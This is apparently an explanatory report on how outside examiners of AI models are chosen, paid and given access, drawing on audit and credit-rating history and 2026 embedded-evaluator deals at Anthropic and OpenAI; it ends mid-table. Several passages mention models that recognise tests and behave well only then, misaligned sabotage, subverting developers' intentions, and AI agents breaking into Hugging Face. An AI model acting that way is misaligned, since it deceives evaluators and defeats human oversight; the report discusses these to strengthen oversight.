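None of this stops a model from recognising that it is being tested. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected laboratory tests and changed the engine's performance during them. The cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so comparing fingerprints would not have exposed the cheating. Fresh questions would catch a model that had memorised the old ones, but not one that behaves well whenever a conversation looks like a test.

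### Append-only logs

An append-only log is a record whose keeper can add entries but can't secretly remove them. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so if Larkfield deletes its fourth test, the fifth entry no longer matches the entry before it. Larkfield could recalculate all the later entries, but that would change the final hash, and anyone who had saved the old hash would notice.

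Outsiders therefore need to save the log's latest hash at regular intervals and compare the hashes they saved. Otherwise Larkfield could keep two logs and show customers the more flattering one. Larkfield also has to enter each test before the run begins, so that it can't wait for the score and leave out the failures.

With these precautions, a log prevents an owner from erasing, rewriting or backdating an official run, but it doesn't show what happened in the run. noze makes this point about ordinary cloud service logs, which record that someone called a model but not which weights produced the answer. Attaching a cryptographic proof or an attestation to each entry provides the missing evidence.

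If the owner never enters a run in the log, no hash breaks. An owner could run ten tests, enter only three, and still have an intact log.

### Double-blind evaluation

Evaluators often want to keep their questions secret even during the test, and owners want to keep their weights secret from evaluators. Trask and colleagues, who work at Google, the evaluation nonprofit AVERI and several other organisations, built a system that keeps both secret.

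The owner and the evaluator agree to a test, and one of them starts a secure enclave. Each side checks the chip's signed statement of what software is running. The owner then uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, both encrypted. Either side may hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both of them, as agreed beforehand.

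In the first live trial, AVERI tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions never before shown to any model. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions.

This arrangement keeps the owner from training on the questions, even for its next model, so the evaluator can use them again. If the evaluator receives the result directly, the owner can't hide it from everyone. But whoever starts the enclave can switch it off. An owner with that power might stop a test it regretted, although the evaluator would know that a test had begun.

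Trask and colleagues disclose that the trial also fell short of the design. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and AVERI agreed to go ahead even though it couldn't inspect all of it. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. The evaluator therefore had to trust the model's owner more than the term "double-blind" suggests. These seem to be problems of a first attempt, and another cloud company could host the next trial.

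Even a flawless double-blind protocol covers only the tests run under it. An owner could agree to five double-blind evaluations and mention only one in its system card, leaving the other four hidden unless their evaluators are free to disclose them. The owner could also rehearse on similar questions beforehand.

### Fingerprints, transcripts and delayed release

A proposal from August 2026 combines several of these ideas. The owner would include a fingerprint in the name of every model version it offers. It would run the tests for its system card inside secure hardware that keeps an unalterable record, including complete transcripts. It would also deposit the model with a third party, which would release it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models had overtaken it on every danger the owner tracks.

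The fingerprint would stop an owner from testing one version and selling another. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes proof of which version is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful, since users could check whether an outside evaluation still applies. Developers also have a reason to want this proof, because it would reveal tampering by an insider.

The transcripts would stop an owner from quoting only the good parts of a test, because each would cover a whole recorded run. They would not show whether every run had been recorded.

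Delayed release reveals more than any other repair here, because it lets outsiders run the tests that the owner left out. Once Larkfield's model is public, anyone can split a weapon request into pieces and see how the model responds. They still won't learn how often Larkfield ran that test, but they will know what the test would have found. A company that expects this has less to gain from hiding a failure.

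The drawback is that customers may have relied on the model for years before its weights are released. Companies will also resist giving away weights that were expensive to produce, even old ones, and a dangerous model might never meet the conditions for release.

### What a complete record would take

To prove that no other run took place, an owner would have to account for every computer that could have run the model. This is hard because a test uses so little computing. By Solberg's figures, running those 600 conversations without a proof takes about 20 minutes on one GPU, so a company with 100,000 such GPUs could run seven million tests of that size in a day. Even if a meter missed only a tiny fraction of the company's computing, that fraction could include every test that mattered.

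The meter would also have to distinguish tests from ordinary use. A tester who asks for weapon instructions in pieces looks much like a customer doing the same, and the owner could send its tests through customer accounts. Telling them apart might require someone to read customers' conversations. Because the weights are a file, an employee could also copy them to a contractor's computer that has no meter, or change them slightly so that the tested model has a different fingerprint from the one on sale.

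Metering may still be worthwhile for larger jobs, such as training a new model, which occupies many machines for a long time. For safety tests, it could catch a careless owner but probably not a determined one.

The alternative is for customers, insurers and regulators to ignore any result unless the owner entered the run in a public log before it started, and to judge the model on all of its logged runs together. Larkfield could still run any tests it liked in private, but it couldn't cite a lucky pass from them.

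Readers can enforce this rule without knowing anything about the owner's computers, because they only have to check that a result is in the log and look at what else is there. But the rule works only if they refuse evidence from outside the log, even when it comes with a valid proof. If one large customer accepts such evidence, owners have a reason to keep producing it.

The rule, like a test register, still lets an owner enter only the tests it already knows its model will pass. Larkfield's seven failures would appear in the log only if someone other than the owner decided which tests the model had to take.

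## Who chooses and pays the examiner

An outside examiner could pick tests that Larkfield would rather avoid. But if Larkfield hires the examiner, pays its fee and can replace it next year, the examiner has a good reason to keep Larkfield happy.

Suppose the examiner makes a profit of $200,000 a year from Larkfield and expects to keep the work for ten more years unless it reports a serious failure. Reporting one would cost it $2 million. If it omits the failure and someone finds out, it loses $10 million in business from other clients. On average, it gains by keeping quiet whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%.

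Few examiners would consciously reason this way, but they may still favour a client without meaning to. Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try.

An owner's influence over an examiner comes from four powers, and each can distort the result in its own way:

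- Choosing the examiner. Larkfield can go to the most lenient laboratory. Other laboratories notice who gets the work, so even a strict one has a reason to relax.
- Paying. Larkfield can withhold the next contract after a bad report, or pay too little for the examiner to do the job properly.
- Setting the scope. Larkfield can ask an honest, well-paid examiner to run only the three tests that its model passes, then truthfully advertise an independent examination.
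- Publishing. Larkfield can file away a bad report, as Arconic did with the French fire test of its cassette panels.

Taking away one power may achieve little if the owner keeps the others.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on choosing and paying examiners comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, certain highly polluting factories have had to submit an outside audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and smoke, and sends a report to the factory and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules fixed what the auditor had to measure, and the regulator could ban an auditor for false reports. The factory therefore had little control over the audit's scope or publication, but it chose and paid the auditor.

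Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that this was enough to ruin the system. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

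1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

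Near the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but re-checks found 59% of factories over it. The auditors reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), while only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, the share of readings that passed was 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the re-checks. Under the new rules, this gap shrank to about 5 points.

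Better auditors don't explain the improvement. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, 15 in the second year, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass under the new rules. Any sympathy these auditors felt for their clients evidently mattered less once their incentives changed.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories under the new rules. J-PAL, the researchers' own network, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The fall came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten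 times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where factories expected the regulator to act on them.

The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. Part of the fall comes from a few very dirty factories under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues believe those readings were genuine, because the same factories had poor records and high levels of other pollutants. They tentatively put the reform's costs at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300.

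### Why no single part gets the credit

Every factory under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and some would probably fail alone. If factories could still choose, a fixed fee would not stop them from looking for a lenient auditor. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing them. Random assignment would do little good if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking readings.

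The accuracy bonus may have mattered. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at factories under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have caused the rise.

The experiment is therefore good evidence for a system that assigns AI examiners, pays them properly and checks their work, but much weaker evidence for a fund that only chooses and pays them.

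The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objects that nobody needed a long, expensive experiment to learn that independent auditors are more honest, and that the old system was a very bad baseline. The second objection matters more for AI, because an examiner who already runs real tests has less room to improve than an auditor who never took a reading. The same reform might therefore have a smaller effect.

Gujarat kept at least part of the reform. The regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that helped fund the experiment. J-PAL reports that since March 2015 software has assigned auditors at random across the state, so neither factories nor officials choose them, and that factories pay a fixed charge. It gives no details of re-checks or accuracy pay under the permanent scheme. If these produced much of the experiment's effect,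 a permanent scheme without them may be weaker.

### Enron and the reform of financial audit

Company auditors are the most familiar examiners paid by the clients they examine. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the American energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron was concealing debts and inflating its profits, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

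Andersen stopped auditing public companies the following year, so it had a great deal to lose, but its reputation still didn't protect investors. This may be because the partners who served Enron depended on its fees far more than the firm as a whole did, while everyone at the firm shared the risk.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which took the choice of auditor away from a public company's executives and gave it to an audit committee. The committee is made up of company directors who may not take consulting or other fees from the company. The Act also banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, such as bookkeeping and designing financial computer systems.

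The Act's largest innovation was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It publishes a report on each inspection. Public companies and broker-dealers fund it through a levy.

The company still pays its own auditor and can keep the same firm indefinitely. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress left that requirement out.

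### Shopping for an audit opinion

A company that expects a bad opinion from its auditor may look for another firm. Early research found that companies that switched auditors rarely received better opinions afterwards, which seemed to show that this didn't work. Clive Lennox argued in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000) that comparing opinions before and after a switch was the wrong test.

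Suppose a struggling company has a 60% chance of a bad opinion if it keeps its auditor and a 50% chance if it switches. Switching lowers its risk, even though half of such companies that switch still get a bad opinion. Testing whether companies shop successfully for opinions therefore requires comparing the opinion each company received with the one it would have received if it had made the opposite choice. Lennox estimated this for British companies and found that they would have received bad opinions more often if they had made the opposite choice, which suggests that their shopping succeeded.

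His estimates depend on a statistical model of hypothetical audit opinions. But they point to a form of shopping that is easy to miss, in which a company keeps an auditor because the auditor is lenient. An AI company that has used one laboratory for years could be doing this too.

American rules make some opinion shopping visible. A public company that changes its auditor must normally report the change within four business days and describe any serious disagreements with the old auditor over the previous two years. The old auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. If the company asked the new auditor beforehand what opinion it might give, the company must disclose that too.

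A similar rule would force Larkfield to reveal that it had dropped a laboratory after a failed test, and the laboratory could correct a misleading explanation. Larkfield might get around it by talking to three laboratories before hiring any of them, because the American rule covers only talks with the firm that gets the job.

### The audit regulator in 2026

An inspector also depends on whoever appoints it and approves its budget. For the PCAOB, that is the SEC.

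In May 2025, Republicans on a House committee advanced a measure to abolish the board, but the Senate's parliamentarian later struck it out. In July, the board's chair resigned at the request of the SEC's chairman, according to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025). The board's budget was then cut by 9% and its staff by about 5%, Canadian Accountant reports. In January 2026, the SEC appointed four new members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of Ernst & Young, one of the firms the board inspects, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back* (2026).

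The first inspection results under the new board were much better than those of the previous two years. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in the 2025 inspections, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the overall fall at 1 in 14,000. It suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed, but describes this as speculation because the law keeps the process secret. The firms may really have improved, since their results were already getting better. Investors have no good way to tell better audits from more lenient inspections.

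Other changes could reduce outside scrutiny further. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports a proposal to drop a 2024 requirement that the largest auditors have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that Logothetis also wants inspectors to use the firms' own assessments to find risky audits, though the board could then inspect more of those audits.

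The board is still a substantial regulator. In November 2026 it set up five specialised enforcement units (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). It also approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must clear (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). A levy gives the board money that no single audited company controls, but it hasn't protected the board from a change of government.

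### Shopping for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and needed high ratings to sell them to cautious investors. A bank could ask several agencies for provisional ratings, and it typically paid only the agencies that went on to issue final ones. The bank therefore chose its examiner, paid it and controlled which ratings the public saw.

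Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that letting issuers choose which ratings to publish can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies give a security a numerical score, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the issuer publishes only the highest score, it will be 0.85σ too high on average. This inflation is small for a simple security, because σ is small, and larger for a complicated one, because honest agencies disagree more about it.

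AI models are probably harder to judge than mortgage securities, since examiners have no long record of past failures to learn from. If honest examiners often disagree about a model, its owner has more to gain by asking several of them.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) adds agencies that may lie and investors who take ratings at face value. In its model, an agency privately receives an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad, then offers the issuer a rating. It earns a fee if the issuer accepts, but its reputation suffers if an investment it rated highly later defaults. The agency inflates its rating when the fee is worth more than the expected damage. This is more likely in a boom, when defaults are rare and more investors are trusting.

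In the model, two rating agencies can serve investors worse than one. A second agency gives a bad investment another chance of a good rating, just as a second private test gives an unsafe AI model another chance to pass. A trusting investor who sees one good rating doesn't ask about the other. Accrediting more AI examiners could do harm in the same way if owners are still allowed to choose which reports to publish.

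The evidence from mortgage securities and similar products broadly fits these models. Bolton and colleagues cite research which found that agencies often adjusted the output of their own rating models, usually upwards. The research also found that ratings of mortgage securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom, and that large issuers got more favourable ratings. Losing a client could be expensive, because 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of the subprime mortgage deals in one SEC sample. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

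The rating agencies also made mistakes. The president of Standard & Poor's told Congress in 2008 that the agency's data and assumptions had led it to significantly underestimate how bad things could get. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* lists shopping as one of several possible causes of inflated ratings. Shopping and mistakes are compatible explanations, since an issuer that shops around benefits from the agencies' mistakes.

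### Upfront fees and preliminary ratings

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the three main credit rating agencies that issuers would pay them upfront, whatever rating they gave. Bolton and colleagues find that this removes an agency's reason to inflate its rating, but that an issuer can still pay for several ratings and publish the best. They conclude that the public must automatically see every rating an issuer asks for. They also warn that an agency with a guaranteed fee may put less effort into accuracy, so someone may need to oversee its methods.

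OpenAI's promise to pay assessors whatever they find resembles the Cuomo agreement, and it leaves the same gap.

In October 2009, the SEC proposed that an issuer using a credit rating to sell a registered security should also disclose any preliminary ratings it had received from other agencies, including informal spoken indications. Investors would have learned how many agencies the issuer had approached. The SEC never adopted the proposal, which would not have covered the many complex securities that banks sold privately without registering them.

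Another approach was to let rival agencies publish unsolicited ratings of a security. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010) describes a measure that gave them access to the data they would need. Nobody pays for an unsolicited rating, though, and Bolton and colleagues called them extremely rare at the time. AI companies could likewise open their models to any qualified examiner, but thorough tests might never happen unless someone paid for them.

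### The plan to assign raters

In May 2010 the Senate passed an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have stopped issuers from choosing which agency gave a complex security its first rating. A board with a majority of investors would have assigned the agency instead. Issuers could still have bought further ratings.

The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, weakened this. According to the U.S. Code, the SEC had to study the idea and then create an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". The Senate's plan was the default unless the SEC found a better one, but the wording also gave the SEC room to decide that no system was necessary.

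The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) listed some difficulties with the plan. Someone would have to set the fees. Investors might assume the government stood behind a rating from an agency it had assigned, and the plan might raise constitutional problems. The three largest agencies accounted for about 94% of outstanding ratings on these securities, so a board would have had few experienced alternatives.

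The SEC's staff finished the study in December 2012. According to Orrick, the staff compared an assignment system with changes to the data-sharing programme and with other ways of paying agencies, then recommended a roundtable. The SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) notes that the Commission itself had expressed no view. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013, and no assignment rule followed.

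Congress gave the SEC a deadline for the study but none for the rule, so the old system could continue as long as the SEC did nothing. A law on AI examiners could avoid this by making assignment start automatically on a fixed date unless the regulator adopts something stricter.

### Choosing AI examiners at random

Random assignment works best when most examiners are good. Suppose Larkfield has an unsafe model and there are five approved laboratories. Four would each pass the model 5% of the time, while the fifth is lenient and would pass it 60% of the time. If their verdicts are independent, the chance that Larkfield gets a pass it can publish depends heavily on how it finds its examiner.

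| How Larkfield gets its examiner | Chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|
| Tries all five and publishes the best verdict | 67% |
| Chooses the lenient laboratory | 60% |
| Draws laboratories at random, with up to three attempts | 44% |
| Draws one laboratory at random | 16% |
| Draws one at random after the lenient laboratory loses its approval | 5% |

The third row shows why an owner should not be able to withdraw from an examination and draw again in secret. The last row shows the value of checking examiners as well as assigning them. Checking may be easier for AI than for factories, because a second laboratory can repeat a test on exactly the same model, whereas a factory's pollution varies from day to day.

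A random draw can also assign a model to a laboratory that isn't qualified to test it. Few people know how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a laboratory that is good at this may be poor at testing whether a model could help with cyberattacks. Each danger should therefore have its own draw among laboratories that specialize in it. If only two laboratories specialize in a danger, the owner will know both well and may hope to hire their staff.

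Delay is another problem, because a new examiner must learn how Larkfield's systems work and Larkfield will not want to postpone a launch in the meantime. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning examiners for longer than a year in fields where they need time to learn about a client. An AI examiner with a three-year term could start while Larkfield was still training its model, then be replaced before the two became too close.

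### A common fund for AI assessments

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. As of July 2025, when they wrote, that was about $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, in the same range as the average audit fee of a large American company. Philanthropists could also contribute to the fund.

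The industry's Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial money, and an independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would set standards for assessors and approve their methods. Assessors would have to move on from a company after a set period, and would have a protected way to report interference.

This would remove much of the pressure a single client can exert. But the companies would still supply most of the money, and if contributions were voluntary, they could cut them after a run of bad reports. They might also use their advisory role to argue for entry requirements that kept out strict assessors. A compulsory levy fixed for several years would be safer, though the PCAOB's recent history suggests that the fund's governors would need protection from politicians as well as the industry.

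The fund would also leave some conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many skilled assessors may come from AI companies and still hold shares in them, and that others may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. The fund could exclude anyone with shares in the company under examination, or make assessors wait before taking a job there, but either rule would give it fewer experts to choose from.

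### Insurers, buyers and governments as clients

An examiner could instead work for someone who loses money if the report is wrong, such as an insurer, and who therefore wants to know about any defects. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. It grew into the TÜV organisations, whose work now includes inspecting cars and medical devices.

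An AI insurer would similarly want to know about Larkfield's seven failures, at least those that could lead to a claim. It would care much less about harm its policy didn't cover. It might also keep the report to itself and charge Larkfield more, which would leave Larkfield's customers no better informed.

Buyers have a more direct interest in the truth, but each would prefer someone else to pay. If one hospital commissions an examination and publishes it, every other hospital can read it for free. Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors but began charging issuers around 1970. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it too easy for investors to share ratings without paying. A group of hospitals could split the cost, or a ministry could pay for an examination on behalf of all of them.

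A government could also employ the examiners directly. They would not need Larkfield's business, and the government could give them legal powers to demand information. But it would have to compete with AI companies for the same experts, usually at lower salaries, and a new government could cut the budget or change the leadership. A public examiner with a long queue might also delay safe models, or rush its work to avoid blame for delays.

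Combining these options seems more promising than using any one alone. A compulsory levy could pay for private specialists, a random draw could assign them, and a public body could re-check a sample of their work. The public body would also have to set the minimum scope, let examiners add their own tests, and receive every result directly, as the FDA does from some food laboratories. Without these conditions, Larkfield could still ask a randomly chosen examiner for only the three easy tests.

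Larkfield would also have to give the examiner access. METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models, currently get access through agreements with the companies they examine.

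## What AI companies now let outside evaluators see and publish

When an examiner works by agreement with a model's owner, the owner decides how much the examiner can see and often how much it can publish. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began to admit embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside the company with access to its internal systems. Both companies also gave up some control over the resulting reports, though how much varies a good deal between agreements.

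### Terms before the autumn of 2026

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. An assessor had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The contracts treated OpenAI's unreleased models, all their output, and whatever the assessor discovered by using them as confidential. One excerpt also made the contract's terms confidential, so an assessor could not freely tell readers the rules it had worked under.

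OpenAI said it reviewed assessors' reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it listed several that the assessors later published. That list can only include reports OpenAI approved. If Larkfield also had the right to approve reports before publication, it could commission ten and approve three.

Anthropic was already giving the nonprofit METR more freedom. METR reviews Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, which assess the risk that a model's misaligned actions lead to a catastrophe. For a review in October 2025, METR (2025) interviewed key employees and read unredacted internal material. For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the full text and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, so readers had an outside opinion on passages they couldn't see.

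METR also published its disagreements with Anthropic's report. It accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it found several of the supporting claims weak and thought the model's awareness of being tested might have compromised some of the evidence. Anthropic revised the report during the review, but METR reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions separately and published both reviews, so its criticisms of the original stayed public. It advised readers to rely on the review of the original.

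METR was still reviewing an argument that Anthropic had written. A reviewer in that position can say the evidence is weak but may never hear of a test the report leaves out.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a joint exercise with four companies. Each shared its most capable internal model and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR gave each company a private report, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote a public report that did not need the companies' approval. But a company could withdraw at any point, and METR noted redactions only if they were highly relevant. The right to withdraw is valuable to an owner because it can see how an examination is going before deciding whether to stay.

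In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI let outside evaluators see more than they could publish. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what they had been made to leave out, although they had done so in some earlier work. They said they expected more transparency next time.

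The two groups had better terms when they investigated a July break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents running on OpenAI's models. METR took no payment from OpenAI for this work, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI could again redact non-public information, but this time the investigators could tell readers that it had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

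METR and Redwood's access improved only as their review went on. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits, and it supplied more complete transcripts on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters investigation, adds that METR and Redwood edited their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents.

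An auditor who wants next year's fee is under similar pressure. METR needed companies to give it access again, though it had no fee to lose.

### Promises and negotiations in September and October

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the pace of progress and proposed embedded evaluators as a first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in response that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have editorial independence. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles also called for time to fix any problems before publication.

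In private negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Few organisations are qualified to do this work, so such a ban would leave even fewer available and make each one more dependent on a single company.

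Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters's sources are anonymous, but their account is close to the contract terms OpenAI had published a year earlier. One source said that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

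### Anthropic and METR

A week later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything it knows about its models' safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company lets evaluators see this material and report their conclusions.

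Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, CNA reports. Anthropic's employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It adds that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The six also may not share what they learn with their METR colleagues, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

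METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions, only in narrow categories defined beforehand. Like registering a pass mark, defining the categories beforehand stops Anthropic from adding new ones after reading an unwelcome finding. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was redacted. METR has said that its report will describe its scope, access and limitations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

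No other evaluator has these rights yet. Anthropic has three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
3. The top tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access. METR is the only member.

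SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. At that tier, Anthropic can still block publication of the review, even though it covers one of the dangers that worries people most. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterward. A probation period is reasonable because new evaluators might misread the company's systems, but it also gives them a reason to be agreeable in their first report.

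Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose them or end an examination over a disagreement. Anthropic chose METR, and no law requires it to keep METR.

The evaluator's pay is a bigger concern in Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Under Anthropic's own criteria,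 an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it examines. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's fees, but Enron's fees were also a small part of the income of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a wider interest in their trusting the technology.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and agreed on a separate task with each.

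- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two agreeing on its scope.
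- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

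Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in enough detail to compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
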